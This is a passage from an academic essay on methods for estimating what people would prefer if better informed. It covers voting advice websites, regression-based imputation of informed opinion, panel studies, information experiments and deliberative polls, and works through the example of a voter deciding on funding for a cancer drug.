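The Christian Democratic alliance was the best match for 5% to 32% of people, and the liberal alliance for 0.3% to 23%, depending on the set of statements. Nobody had changed an answer, and every statement had already met the designers' standards for relevance and clarity.

These ranges show the most extreme results from half a million sets, and most results were closer together. The Christian Democrats averaged 16%, and they fell between 12% and 20% in about two-thirds of sets. The ranges may still understate the variation, because every set came from the same 50 statements. On average, the socialist alliance was the best match for 39% of people, though it won only about 16% of the vote. People don't vote on policy alone, so this gap doesn't prove that the list was biased. But as Walgrave and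 colleagues acknowledge, a different list might have favored other parties.

Giving more weight to the issues that parties emphasized in their manifestos didn't help. It increased the average standard deviation of the parties' shares from 4.3 to 5.5 percentage points, because including or leaving out a heavily weighted statement had a larger effect.

A modeler who chooses the statements for a questionnaire is choosing part of the idealization. If the questionnaire asks Ruth three questions about compassion for patients and one about the health budget, compassion will usually count for more, even if each question is fair and each answer has the same weight.

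### Values that depend on the facts

A voting advice website can correct Ruth's mistakes about what the parties propose, but not her mistakes about what the proposals would do. In the example, she agrees that the health service should pay for the drug, and the site treats this as one of her values. But she may agree only because she thinks the drug adds years of life. Suppose she learned that it adds about ten weeks and changed her answer from +1 to −1. Party X would then be a total of 1 point away from her and party Y 6 points away, so X would win under either formula.

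Lau and colleagues' measure has the same weakness, because it too takes policy opinions as given. It also counts party loyalty as a preference, so if Ruth identifies with party Y because she wrongly believes that it opposes the fuel tax, the measure corrects that belief but still counts her loyalty in Y's favor.

The general problem is that people's stated values may depend on what they know. Let $v(k)$ be the values that Ruth would state if her knowledge were $k$, and let $U_j(v,k)$ be how well option $j$ serves the values $v$ given the facts in $k$. The method picks the option with the highest

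$$U_j\big(v(k_0),\,k_1\big)$$

which combines the values she states now with the facts she would learn. Her reflective verdict, if she judged by the same rule, would be the option with the highest

$$U_j\big(v(k_1),\,k_1\big)$$

The choice predicted from a person's stated values and the facts is sure to match the one she would make once informed only if learning the facts would leave her values unchanged, or change them too little to affect which option comes first. Fred's wish for a diamond passes this test. An opinion about a policy often doesn't, because it is partly a prediction about what the policy will do.

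The modeler could ask Ruth to rate how much she cares about more basic goals, such as giving dying patients more time, not abandoning them, and doing the most good with the health budget. Experts would then use the correct survival figure to estimate how well the drug serves each goal. But someone would have to decide how far giving a patient ten more weeks counts as not abandoning them, and expertise in pharmacology doesn't settle that. The more basic the stated goals are, the more judgments like this the modeler has to make.

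Her basic goals may not be stable either. She might give the budget a low rating because she has never thought about the patients the same money could treat. An experience such as nursing her husband could also change what she cares about, even if she answered the questionnaire carefully.

The laboratory election offers only a little evidence on how often people keep their values when their factual beliefs are corrected. When the computed choice disagreed with a participant's own informed judgment, the participant's values might have changed, or the survey might have measured them badly. The 74% agreement rate doesn't show which happened. Participants also learned only about two candidates, not about a subject like the economics of health care.

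### When people have no stated view

The method can't use values that people haven't stated. StemWijzer lets users skip a statement, while the Danish site requires an answer and offers no neutral option. If Ruth has never thought about drug funding, she can leave it out on StemWijzer but has to guess on the Danish site. A neutral option doesn't solve this, because people choose the middle answer for various reasons, including not knowing enough, according to earlier research cited by Knudsen and colleagues.

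Lau and colleagues' measure likewise includes only the considerations on which a voter expressed a preference. The vote computed for someone with few opinions might therefore depend mostly on party loyalty, so the method is least informative for the people whose conclusions on reflection are hardest to predict.

Some sites now try to help people understand the statements before they answer. Garzia and colleagues describe three experiments in which a chatbot that explained the statements reduced users' confusion and made them feel better informed. Such an explanation could give Ruth a view where she had none, but it might also shape that view.

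### The case for leaving values alone

The best argument for the method is that it interferes less with a person's own priorities than predicting how those priorities would change. If Ruth puts patients' comfort first, the modeler has to put it first too. She can also inspect the result, since a site can show her which answers counted for or against each party, and she can object if it got her views wrong. She couldn't easily check a prediction of what she would think after a month of study.

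This argument is strongest when people have clear goals and are mistaken only about which option serves them. Someone who wants lower fuel taxes but supports a party that plans to raise them has made this kind of mistake, and correcting it takes very little theory. Voting advice websites also leave the final decision to the user, so a bad match does limited harm if people treat it as a suggestion.

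The argument is weaker when the computed choice replaces the person's own. Ruth's stated support for the drug would then count in full, even if she would withdraw it after hearing the survival figure. The modeler could tell her the figure and ask again, which would respect her priorities better than keeping her first answer or guessing her second. But if the modeler has to do this for every opinion that might rest on a mistake, the method no longer saves people the trouble of becoming informed.

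## Predicting informed opinion from better-informed people

The modeler could find people like Ruth who already know a lot and see what they think, instead of telling her the survival figure and asking her again. If most well-informed people of her age, income and religion oppose paying for the cancer drug, the modeler predicts that she would oppose it too if she knew more. This method, called imputation, needs only an opinion survey that includes a short knowledge test.

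### How imputation works

The method has five steps:

1. Test each respondent's political knowledge, for instance by asking which party controls the legislature or what office a named person holds.
2. Record the respondent's opinion on the policy, along with background traits such as age, sex, income, education and religion.
3. Fit a regression that predicts the opinion from knowledge, background and the interaction between the two.
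4. Set everyone's knowledge score to the maximum, leave their background alone, and compute the probability that each person would support the policy.
5. Average these probabilities over all respondents.

Let $Y_i$ be 1 if person $i$ supports the policy and 0 if not. Let $K_i$ be the person's knowledge score, from 0 to 1, and let $X_i$ be their background. A typical regression is

$$\ln\frac{P(Y_i=1)}{P(Y_i=0)}=\alpha+\beta K_i+\gamma X_i+\delta K_iX_i$$

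The last term is the interaction, which allows knowledge to move people with different backgrounds in different directions. Setting $K_i=1$ gives each person's predicted probability of support if informed:

$$\hat p_i=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha+\beta+\gamma X_i+\delta X_i)}}$$

The average of $\hat p_i$ over all $n$ respondents is the estimate of informed opinion, and the information effect for the whole public is that average minus the support people actually report:

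$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat p_i-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}Y_i$$

Suppose a survey asks about the cancer drug, the public consists of two equally large groups, and everyone is either informed or not.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Whole public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share who are informed | 20% | 60% | 40% |
| Support among the informed | 70% | 50% | 55% |
| Support among the rest | 40% | 60% | 47% |
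| Observed support | 46% | 54% | 50% |
| **Imputed support** | **70%** | **50%** | **60%** |

Half the public supports the drug. Among informed people alone, support is 55%, but three-quarters of them belong to group 2, so this figure mostly reflects group 2's views. Some surveys produce such a figure by asking questions hard enough that uninformed people answer "don't know", and then ignoring those people. Ahlstrom-Vij objects that the people who drop out come mainly from particular social groups. Imputation corrects for this by assigning everyone in group 1 the 70% support found among that group's informed members, and everyone in group 2 the 50% found among theirs, for an average of 60%.

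The interaction matters here because information raises support in group 1 and lowers it in group 2. A simple linear regression without the interaction would estimate that knowledge raises everyone's support by 6 points, and would put informed support at about 54%.

The example also shows why individual opinions can shift more than overall support. People's probabilities of support change by 14 points on average, but some of the changes are in opposite directions, so overall support changes by 10 points.

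### What the prediction says about Ruth

Suppose Ruth is an uninformed member of group 1 who supports the drug. Imputation gives her a 70% chance of supporting it if informed. It gives the same 70% to an uninformed member of group 1 who opposes the drug, because the prediction depends only on a person's background.

The survey doesn't show how to use Ruth's own answer to improve the prediction. Of every 100 uninformed people in group 1, 40 support the drug now and 70 would if informed. Perhaps all 40 supporters would keep their view and 30 of the 60 opponents would join them. Or perhaps all 60 opponents would switch to support, and only 10 of the 40 supporters would stay. Ruth's chance of still supporting the drug if informed could therefore be anywhere from 25% to 100%, even if the group totals are right.

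This doesn't matter for a proposal like modelled democracy, which needs only the total. But the survey doesn't justify telling Ruth that the model shows what *she* would think.

The totals can also be unreliable when a group has few informed members. In a survey of 1,000 people, group 1 would include about 100 informed people, so the 70% figure would have a margin of error of about 9 points. If only 2% of the group were informed, the estimate for half the public would come from ten people, with a margin of about 28 points. A regression can make the estimate more precise by using data from other groups, but only by assuming that knowledge has similar effects in all of them.

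### Estimates for elections and policies

In 1996, Bartels used imputation to test two reasons for optimism about uninformed voters. Such voters might use shortcuts, such as endorsements, to vote as they would if they knew more. Even if they don't, their errors might cancel out across millions of votes. He imputed informed votes for the six US presidential elections from 1972 to 1992, using surveys taken after each one.

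Neither idea held up. On average, a voter's probability of choosing a candidate differed from the imputed one by about ten percentage points. In a later newspaper article, *How smart is the American voter?*, Bartels put voters' actual choices about halfway between fully informed choices and coin flips. Many of the errors canceled out, but incumbent presidents still did almost five points better than they would have with an informed electorate, and Democrats almost two points better. Errors cancel completely only if they are equally common in both directions, and people who know little may be reluctant to vote for an unfamiliar challenger.

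Scott Althaus extended the method to policy questions in *Information Effects in Collective Preferences* (1998). He analyzed American surveys from 1988 and 1992 and found that the public could appear more progressive on some issues, and more conservative on others, than it would if everyone were equally well informed. He traced this both to the public's modest average knowledge and to how unevenly that knowledge was spread across social groups.

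His 2003 book, *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics*, covers more questions. Ahlstrom-Vij reports that the correction shifted support by 6.5 points on average for the public as a whole and by 12.8 points for individuals. It often changed the apparent majority or plurality, and it changed the collective preference on nearly half of the questions about governance. Imputed opinion was more dovish on foreign policy but more interventionist. It was less conservative on the environment and equal rights, but more conservative on morality and the limits of government. The pattern doesn't simply favor one party, which is some reassurance that the method isn't just reflecting the politics of educated people.

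Researchers elsewhere have found smaller effects on votes, though sometimes large enough to matter. Ahlstrom-Vij (2023) summarizes several of their studies in *Political Knowledge*. In six Canadian elections, the average effect was 2.3 points, and one result would probably have changed. In six Swedish elections, right-wing parties gained an average of 2.7 points, and two results would probably have changed. In European Parliament elections in Denmark, Finland and Sweden, the average effect was 3.5 points, but in two cases a party's imputed support differed from its actual support by more than ten points.

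These studies show that informed people often vote differently from uninformed people with similar backgrounds. Whether the uninformed would vote like the informed if they learned more depends on what the knowledge test measures and why the two groups differ.

### What a perfect score stands for

Althaus's book discusses the idea that people's interests are their fully informed preferences. It quotes Jane Mansbridge's 1983 version, in which full information includes what people would know in hindsight if they could live out every choice before making it. In a regression, "fully informed" usually means a perfect score on a civics test. Ruth could get a perfect score without ever having sat with a dying patient or heard of the cancer drug.

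Arthur Lupia objected in 2006 that these tests are elitist. Academics and journalists write the questions, and nobody has shown that a voter needs the answers to choose well. Someone who can't name the chief justice may still know everything that is relevant to her vote.

Ahlstrom-Vij replies in *Political Knowledge* that the questions are diagnostic, much as a medical sign can be good evidence of a disease without being necessary or sufficient for it. People who follow politics usually know who the chief justice is. People who know a lot about one area of politics also tend to know about others, so tests with as few as five questions work about as well as longer ones. In a British survey from 2019, high scores were more common among people who were older, richer, better educated and more likely to vote, which he takes as a sign that the test measures a real resource. This last evidence seems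 weaker, because a test that measured social advantage would produce much the same pattern.

If the test is only meant to pick out people who know a lot, this is a good answer to Lupia. But it makes the idealization vaguer. Learning the chief justice's name wouldn't change Ruth's view of the drug, so raising her score to the maximum must mean giving her whatever usually comes with a high score. That includes broad knowledge of politics, and it may also include an interest in politics, friends who argue about it, and a habit of reading the news. A modeler might not regard all of these as information.

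### What to hold fixed

The modeler also has to decide which background traits to include in the regression. If the regression includes none, everyone gets the same prediction. In the example, that would be 55%, the level of support among all informed people. Ahlstrom-Vij points out that we can learn little from such a model about what any particular person would think. Its prediction of Ruth's informed opinion ignores her income, religion and past.

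Including too many traits causes the opposite problem. If the modeler holds Ruth's party, ideology and attitudes to health spending fixed, hardly any room is left for information to change her mind. Ahlstrom-Vij notes that controlling for all of a person's attitudes would rule out information effects by fiat.

To choose between these extremes, *Do We Live in a “Post-Truth” Era?* (Ahlstrom-Vij, 2021) applies a standard causal rule to imputation. The model should hold fixed any *confounder*, which affects both knowledge and opinion. Gender is an example, since women tend to score lower on political knowledge tests and gender has a modest effect on political behavior. A *mediator* is a trait that knowledge changes and that in turn changes opinion, so holding it fixed would block part of the effect the modeler wants to measure.

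It is often unclear which of the two a trait is. Suppose support for the drug depends entirely on party:

| | Uninformed people | Informed people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share who belong to party A | 40% | 60% |
| Support among members of party A | 80% | 80% |
| Support among members of party B | 30% | 30% |
| Total support | 50% | 60% |

A model without party estimates that being informed raises support by 10 points. A model that controls for party estimates no effect, because informed and uninformed members of the same party give the same answers. The table is consistent with two explanations. Learning about politics may lead people to join party A, in which case the 10 points are a real effect of information. Or party A's members may have learned more because they grew up in homes where people talked about politics, in which case information has no effect.

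A survey that followed people over time could help distinguish these explanations. But even if we knew that learning more would lead Ruth to change parties, we would still have to decide whether her party is part of who she is. If it is, the modeler should hold it fixed and ask what a well-informed member of party B would think. If it is just another opinion, the modeler should let it change. Regression can't settle this choice, because both models could predict people's current answers equally well.

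Bartels left party out because it might result from information, while Althaus included it. Ahlstrom-Vij holds party fixed in modelled democracy as part of a person's political self, but leaves it out of his 2021 models because knowledge probably affects it. These two choices don't contradict each other, since the first is about who Ruth is and the second is about cause and effect, but a modeler who accepts both reasons has to decide which to follow.

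Ahlstrom-Vij got virtually identical results when he reran his 2021 models with party included. But Sekhon, in *The Varying Role of Voter Information Across Democratic Societies*, found that the information effects in Bartels's elections disappear when the model includes party, ideology and their interactions. A modeler could therefore report either a substantial information effect or none from the same surveys, depending on which variables the model includes.

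### Whether information explains the difference

Imputation assumes that informed people differ from uninformed people with the same background only because of information. Let $Y(1)$ be the answer a person would give if informed. The assumption is

$$E[Y(1)\mid K=0,X]=E[Y\mid K=1,X]$$

The left side, which nobody has observed, is the average answer that uninformed people with background $X$ would give if they became informed. The right side is the average answer of people with that background who are already informed.

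In the example, informed members of group 1 are 30 points more likely to support the drug than uninformed members. Suppose many of the informed members work in hospitals, and this accounts for half of the gap. Learning about politics wouldn't give Ruth a job in a hospital, so the model should raise her predicted chance of supporting the drug by only 15 points. If hospital work also accounts for half of the gap in group 2, informed support among the whole public is 55%, and the information effect falls from 10 points to 5.

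If few people in a group are informed, and those few are unusual, they can distort the estimate for the group. *Erikson, Althaus, and Why I'm Grateful to be in Econ*, a blog post by the economist Bryan Caplan, quotes a review by the political scientist Robert Erikson, who is unconvinced by Althaus's results. One of these, Erikson notes, is that full information would push opinion on redistribution to the right, most of all among the poor. Caplan suspects that political scientists reject this result because they don't like it. A better reason for caution is that poor people who know a lot about politics may differ from other poor people in ways the survey didn't record. They might have grown up in richer families, for example, or expect to earn more later.

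### Following the same voters over time

Sekhon tried to reduce this problem by using three American surveys that each interviewed the same people several times: one during the 1980 campaign, one from 1972 to 1976, and one from 1992 to 1996. If information matters, someone whose knowledge changes should be more likely to change their vote than a similar person whose knowledge stays the same.

He matched each person whose knowledge changed with someone whose knowledge didn't. The two had to have the same party and the same initial vote or vote intention for the Republican. He matched them on everything else in the first interview by using several hundred variables to estimate how likely each person's knowledge was to change. He chose the matches before looking at the results, so he couldn't pick matches that gave an answer he liked.

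In September, information seemed to matter. People whose knowledge changed between January and June were more likely to have changed their vote intention, by 11 points in the 1980 survey and 34 points in the 1990s survey. By the November election, neither survey showed a significant difference.

These figures rely on interviewers' ratings of how informed people seemed, and they count both rises and falls in the rating as changes. Sekhon therefore also looked at people who learned where Ronald Reagan, the Republican challenger in 1980, stood on five issues. By September they were 18 points more likely to have changed their vote preference, mostly toward Reagan. By November the difference had disappeared because less informed people had moved toward him too. Sekhon suggests that the campaign gave them the cues they needed.

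In Mexico's 2000 election, which ended the world's oldest one-party regime, less informed people did not vote as if they were informed. Sekhon found that people who learned to place the opposition party, the PAN, on a left–right scale were about 21 percentage points more likely to have changed their vote by election day than those who did not. The difference was 17 points for learning to place the ruling party, the PRI, and 21 points for learning to name the judiciary as a branch of government. Most of these changes were away from the PRI. Sekhon attributes the result to Mexico's less developed parties, interest groups and polls, which in established democracies help uninformed people vote as if they were informed.

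If Sekhon is right about the United States, much of the gap that Bartels found between informed and uninformed voters must come from something other than information. He also re-estimated Bartels's models with a method that gives less weight to voters whose choices the model predicts very badly. He found no significant effects this way, whereas standard estimation gave significant effects in four of eight elections. He doesn't recommend this as the right analysis, because he thinks a single survey can't show which traits came before the knowledge and which came after.

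The November results are less conclusive than they sound, because failing to detect an effect doesn't show that it is zero. For the weeks before the 1976 election, for example, Sekhon's estimate is 0.6 points with a standard error of 5.1, which is compatible with an effect of about ten points in either direction. But the September effects were large enough to detect with the same methods, so it is still informative that they were no longer detectable by November.

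The results also don't carry over easily to questions like Ruth's. A presidential vote is usually a choice between two parties that spend heavily to tell people what they stand for. Nobody runs a national campaign about a single cancer drug, so Ruth may be more like the Mexican voters. Sekhon himself says his results don't show how opinion would change if people understood technical matters, such as the government's guarantee of debts owed by the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

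He also declines to say who would have won if everyone had been well informed, because candidates, journalists and activists would have behaved differently. Imputing informed opinions requires assuming that they would have behaved the same. That assumption is reasonable if the question is what people would think of the options now available. It is less reasonable for forecasting what an informed country would do, since a company that sells an expensive drug might lower the price once everyone knew that the drug adds only ten weeks.

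### Evidence that other traits produce similar shifts

Matthew Levendusky reached a less drastic conclusion than Sekhon. He found that estimates from a single survey systematically overstate the effect of information. When he used several techniques to reduce the bias, the effects often fell to between a quarter and a half of their original size. A similar reduction would shrink the 10-point effect in the two-group example to between 2.5 and 5 points, which would reverse far fewer majorities.

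Bartels had inferred that information mattered partly because adding knowledge and its interactions made his model fit the data better. In 2015, Douglas Pierce tested imputation by replacing knowledge with the number of adults in each respondent's household, which should have had nothing to do with knowledge. The fit still improved in all five US presidential elections he studied, from 1992 to 2008, and the improvement was statistically significant in three.

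An irrelevant variable should pass a test at the usual 5% level about one time in twenty. Household size might have a real connection with voting, since it depends on things like marriage and age that may affect votes in complicated ways. Either way, a better fit is poor evidence that information changes votes. Pierce's test shows that this way of detecting information effects is too lenient, not that the estimated effects are zero.

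Pierce also changed people's values in the model instead of their knowledge. Changing how authoritarian or egalitarian they were shifted predicted votes about as much as making them fully informed. He concluded that the supposed information effects probably come from the psychological traits of informed people. That may go too far, because different causes can produce shifts of the same size. But his result does mean that a modeler can't conclude from a ten-point shift alone that information caused it.

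People's values might change as they learn, and that change would then be part of the effect of information. Pierce thinks this unlikely, because basic values usually form before people know much about politics, and people tend to interpret new information to fit them. Ahlstrom-Vij leaves authoritarian dispositions out of his model. He cites work suggesting that they are probably innate but that a person's environment affects whether they develop, so he thinks becoming informed early in life could make a difference. Leaving these dispositions out exaggerates the effect of information if Pierce is right, while including them hides some of it if Ahlstrom-Vij is right.

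### Knowledge and the ability to use it

High scorers on a political knowledge test may also be better at understanding and remembering what they read. In *Informed or Overwhelmed?*, Panish (2025) uses American surveys from 2008 to 2020 to separate verbal ability from exposure to political information. He measured verbal ability with a short vocabulary test and exposure in six ways, ranging from people's reported interest in politics to their scores on factual questions. Scores on the factual questions were more closely related to verbal ability than to attention to political news.

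Panish then looked at how consistently liberal or conservative people's opinions were. Among people with very high verbal ability, those who scored highest on an information measure were about 13 points more consistent, on a 100-point scale, than those who scored lowest, but among people with very low verbal ability they were about 6 points less consistent. The drop appeared for fairly technical questions about taxes and spending but not for social questions such as abortion, where people may rely more on gut reactions. Panish suggests that political news overwhelms some people with arguments they can't fit together.

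So Ruth might not reach the opinions of well-informed people if she only received more information. Imputation may be predicting what she would think if she also had the verbal skills that usually go with a high score. Some idealizations, such as coherent extrapolated volition, include better thinking. But a modeler who intends to change only what Ruth knows may also be changing how well she reasons.

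Panish's evidence is correlational, as he stresses, and it concerns how organized people's opinions are, not which side they take. Someone who wants higher health spending and lower business taxes may have thought hard about both. His results on whether opinions were stable over time are mixed. When Panish measured information with factual questions, better-informed people had more stable opinions at every level of ability, and the difference was largest among people with low verbal ability. He thinks this may be because the factual questions partly measure verbal ability.

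The philosopher Michael Hannon has argued that knowledgeable people also tend to be more partisan and better at explaining away evidence they don't like, so their opinions may be poor guides to what others should think. Ahlstrom-Vij replies that some dogmatism is useful in politics because it protects people from lies and misinformation. This is plausible for someone whose beliefs are already mostly true, but the same dogmatism would also keep them from correcting their mistakes.

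Ahlstrom-Vij's 2021 paper found that information effects on immigration, same-sex adoption and gun laws shrank between 2004 and 2016. He takes this as evidence that facts were becoming less important to people's opinions than party and group loyalties. If he is right, a view of gun laws imputed to Ruth from a 2016 survey would partly reflect how informed people followed their parties that year. She might have reached a different view if she had learned the same facts in 2004.

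### Years of learning or months of campaigning

Defenders of imputation can reply to Sekhon that learning where Reagan stood on five issues doesn't make someone well informed. Ahlstrom-Vij, following Althaus, makes a similar point about deliberative polls. Well-informed people know a lot about politics and have habits of thought that help them make sense of new information, and nobody acquires these in a couple of days. People wouldn't acquire them during a few months of an election campaign either. Sekhon acknowledges that he tested only changes in information of the size people commonly undergo.

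Two of his three surveys followed people for about four years, which weakens the reply somewhat. But even in that time, few people who ignore politics are likely to become experts.

A related reply is that Sekhon matched people who belonged to the same party when the survey began. If one of them had joined that party after twenty years of reading the news, the comparison leaves out any effect those years had on the choice. His method therefore estimates the effect of a recent change in knowledge, whereas imputation tries to estimate the effect of a long-standing difference, so both estimates could be correct for the same voters.

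Defenders can also control for the traits that critics have named. Panish named verbal ability, which surveys can measure in a few minutes. Verbal ability could be partly a result of learning, since reading in childhood helps to build it. But Panish found that changes in how often adults read newspapers didn't affect their later vocabulary scores, so holding verbal ability fixed seems reasonable for an adult like Ruth. This would remove one source of bias, though interest in politics, family history and many other differences would remain.

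The reply about years of learning is probably the strongest, but it changes what imputation predicts. If only long experience makes someone informed, the prediction is about what Ruth would say if she had followed politics for much of her adult life, rather than after reading a good briefing on the drug. That Ruth might have chosen different friends, a different job or a different church, yet the regression still uses the job and religion Ruth reported in the survey.

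## Informing a sample of people and observing the change

A modeler who doesn't trust guesses based on better-informed people can inform some people and see what they conclude. Suppose researchers pick a few hundred people at random, tell half of them that the cancer drug adds about ten weeks of life, and ask everyone about the drug before and after. The information effect is the change in support among those who heard the figure minus the change among the others:

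$$\left(\bar Y^{\,\text{heard}}_{\text{after}}-\bar Y^{\,\text{heard}}_{\text{before}}\right)-\left(\bar Y^{\,\text{others}}_{\text{after}}-\bar Y^{\,\text{others}}_{\text{before}}\right)$$

If support falls from 60% to 45% in the group that hears the figure and from 60% to 58% in the group that doesn't, the estimated effect of hearing it is −13 points. Researchers using imputation can mistake the influence of a hospital job for the influence of knowledge. That is less likely here because people are randomly assigned to hear the figure, so those with hospital jobs should be about equally common in both groups.

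Researchers use two designs. In an *information experiment*, they give people a few facts and change nothing else. In a *deliberative poll*, participants receive a briefing, question experts and debate the issue with a group of strangers over a weekend.

### One fact at a time

In *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences* (2001), the political scientist Martin Gilens told randomly chosen Americans either that the crime rate had been falling or that foreign aid took up less than one percent of the federal budget. Those who heard about crime became less keen on spending more on prisons, and those who heard about foreign aid became less keen on cutting it.

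Gilens also found that general political knowledge, which imputation relies on, is a poor measure of whether people know facts like these. Someone can name the chief justice and still think crime is rising. A view imputed to Ruth from people with perfect scores may therefore contain the same factual mistake as her own. The facts had the largest effect on people who already knew a lot about politics, perhaps because they could see what followed from them. So the modeler can't assume that a fact that changes a well-informed person's mind would also change Ruth's.

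In *Evaluating Behaviorally Motivated Policy* (2015), the economists Hunt Allcott and Dmitry Taubinsky used an information experiment to measure buyers' mistakes in dollars. They gave people money to spend on light bulbs and recorded the prices at which each person would choose an efficient fluorescent bulb over an incandescent one. They then told some participants what each bulb would cost to run, and everyone chose again.

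Let $w_0$ be the extra amount someone would pay for the efficient bulb before learning this, and $w_1$ the amount afterward. Allcott and Taubinsky treat the difference, $w_1-w_0$, as the size of the uninformed buyer's mistake. Suppose Ruth would pay $1 extra at first and $3 extra once informed, so her mistake is $2. If the efficient bulb costs $2 more, the information changes what she buys. If it costs $4 more, she values the bulb more but still doesn't buy it.

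A $2 subsidy would lead an uninformed Ruth to buy the bulb exactly when an informed Ruth would buy it without one. But everyone gets the same subsidy, and other people's mistakes are larger or smaller than Ruth's. Allcott and Taubinsky concluded that a moderate subsidy might leave people better off, but that lack of information and attention didn't justify banning incandescent bulbs. A ban would also affect people who still preferred those bulbs after seeing the running costs.

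All this treats the second choice as the correct one. That is easy to accept for light bulbs, because running costs are in dollars, like the price, and there isn't much else to know. It is harder to accept for Ruth's view of the drug, because she might change her answer when she hears the survival figure and change it back when she hears what patients did with the time.

### Helping people choose by their own views

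Some information experiments avoid this difficulty by testing whether information helps people act on the policy views they already hold. Boudreau, Elmendorf and MacKenzie (2022), in *The Civic Option?*, did this during San Francisco's 2018 mayoral election. Respondents answered ten policy questions that the candidates had also answered, then chose between pairs drawn from four of the candidates. Without further information, they picked the candidate closer to their own views 53.8% of the time, barely better than chance. The figure was 60.0% for people who saw party endorsements and 61.4% for people who saw a table of the candidates' positions.

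So even with the answers in front of them, people picked the more distant candidate almost 40% of the time. Some may have ignored the table, and others may have cared about things it left out, such as a candidate's experience. Like voting advice websites, the experiment also takes people's policy views as given, including views based on mistakes.

In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher tested whether a chatbot could inform voters better than a document. They recruited 1,463 California voters before the November 2024 election and assigned each a ballot measure on the minimum wage, rent control, or penalties for theft and drug crimes. Half could read the state's official voter guide, and the others could question a chatbot that drew its answers from the same guide.

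The chatbot raised the share of correct answers to in-depth questions from 75.7% to about 89% but made no difference on basic ones. Participants had the guide or the chatbot open during this quiz, so the result partly measures how well they could look things up. About a third of the messages to the chatbot were pasted quiz questions. When participants took a similar quiz a week later without help, the two groups did equally well.

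The experiment found no clear effect on how people voted, but this doesn't show that information has no effect on votes. Both groups had access to the same facts, so the comparison tests only the effect of how they received them. The estimates are also imprecise. For the crime measure, the chatbot raised the "yes" vote by an estimated 9 points, with a margin of error of about 12. The minimum-wage measure lost by less than 3 points, and an experiment of this size couldn't detect a difference that small.

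### A weekend in Dallas

*Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) describes America in One Room, one of the best-documented deliberative polls. In September 2019, 523 registered voters from across the United States spent a long weekend in Dallas. They discussed the economy, immigration, the environment, health care and foreign policy in moderated groups of about 13, and questioned panels of experts who disagreed with each other. A comparison group of 844 people from the same national survey panel stayed at home and answered essentially the same questionnaires.

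Participants rated 47 proposals from 0 to 10 before and after the event. On 26 of these, Republicans and Democrats started far apart, with many Republicans at one end of the scale and many Democrats at the other. The parties' averages moved closer together on 20 of the 26. Some shifts reached 40 percentage points, among Republicans on the toughest immigration proposals and among Democrats on the most ambitious redistribution plans. The comparison group's ratings hardly changed.

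Fishkin and colleagues also converted answers on the 26 proposals to a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative) and asked the same questions again in July 2020.

| Issue | Before | After the weekend | Ten months later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
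| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |

Opinion moved left on four issues and right on the economy, so the weekend didn't simply push everyone in one direction. But the experiment doesn't show which part of the weekend changed people's minds, which could have been the briefing, the experts, or a conversation with an immigrant over lunch. This matters a lot to a modeler who wants to know what people would think if they had the facts, though not to one who wants to know what they would think after the whole weekend.

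### Who decides what the sample hears

The organizers of a deliberative poll choose the information from which participants draw their own conclusions. For America in One Room, the briefing gave arguments for and against each proposal, and an advisory committee with differing political views checked it for accuracy and balance. This is a sensible safeguard against obvious slant, but someone still has to choose the proposals and decide what counts as balance.

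Suppose nine trials find that Ruth's drug adds about ten weeks, and a tenth finds that it adds six months. A briefing could pass as balanced whether it gave each side equal space or gave the tenth trial a tenth of the space. Equal space makes the evidence look evenly divided, while a tenth of the space may lead readers to dismiss the tenth trial, even if it was the best.

Moderators also have to choose how to divide speaking time. If 13 people share a 90-minute session equally, each can speak for just under seven minutes. When a widower is describing his wife's last weeks, the moderator has to either stop him or let him finish and hear less from the others. Groups in Dallas kept the same members all weekend, which helped people get to know each other but also meant that one forceful speaker could influence the same dozen people on all five issues.

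*Deliberative Distortions?* examines three risks of group discussion: members may grow more alike, become more extreme, or move toward the attitudes of the more advantaged members. If the poorer members of Ruth's group move toward the view of its two doctors, they may have learned something from the doctors or deferred to them. Either would produce the same before-and-after scores, so the modeler would need other evidence, such as whether the poorer members can now explain the doctors' reasons.

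### Whether a weekend makes someone informed

Ahlstrom-Vij and Althaus object that nobody becomes well informed in a couple of days. openDemocracy's *On knowledge and democracy* gives an example from a poll about the European Union. Scores on a nine-question quiz rose during the event, but after three days of deliberation, one group still chose to ask the experts what role the European Parliament plays in the EU.

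People who don't know what a parliament does are unlikely to judge well which powers it should have. The objection is weaker for narrower questions. To judge the cancer drug, Ruth needs the survival figure, the price, the concept of opportunity cost and a rough idea of what the alternatives would do for other patients. She could learn most of this in a weekend without becoming well informed about politics in general. But she would still have no experience of serious illness and would have had little time to notice how the new facts affect her other beliefs.

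Deliberative polls have an important advantage over imputation because participants draw their own conclusions. When Ruth hears that the drug adds ten weeks, she decides for herself whether ten weeks is a lot. Nobody has to infer her values from her earlier answers, set the weight of each consideration or assume that her values will stay the same. If the figure makes her care more about the budget, her final answer reflects that. A modeler can accept Althaus's point and still prefer a partly informed Ruth's answer to a calculation of what a fully informed Ruth would say.

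### How well the experiment agrees with imputation

In *Knowledge and collective preferences*, Patrick Sturgis (2003) estimated the informed opinion of respondents in a deliberative poll twice, once from their answers after deliberating and once with the regression method of Bartels and Althaus. The two methods gave broadly similar results. Both indicated that political awareness strongly affects individuals' preferences. Many of these individual effects canceled out, so most shifts in collective opinion were modest, but the shifts were substantial on a significant minority of issues.

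Sturgis takes the agreement as some support for both methods. This is reasonable because the methods are prone to different errors, which are unlikely to produce the same answer regularly. Researchers using imputation can mistake the traits of informed people for the effects of information, while those running a deliberative poll can mistake deference or group pressure for learning.

When most shifts are modest, two methods can fairly easily produce similar estimates of informed opinion. Suppose 50% of people support a policy, imputation puts informed support at 53%, and a deliberative poll puts it at 47%. The estimates are only six points apart, but they disagree about whether information raises or lowers support. Agreement is stronger evidence when both methods show a large shift in the same direction.

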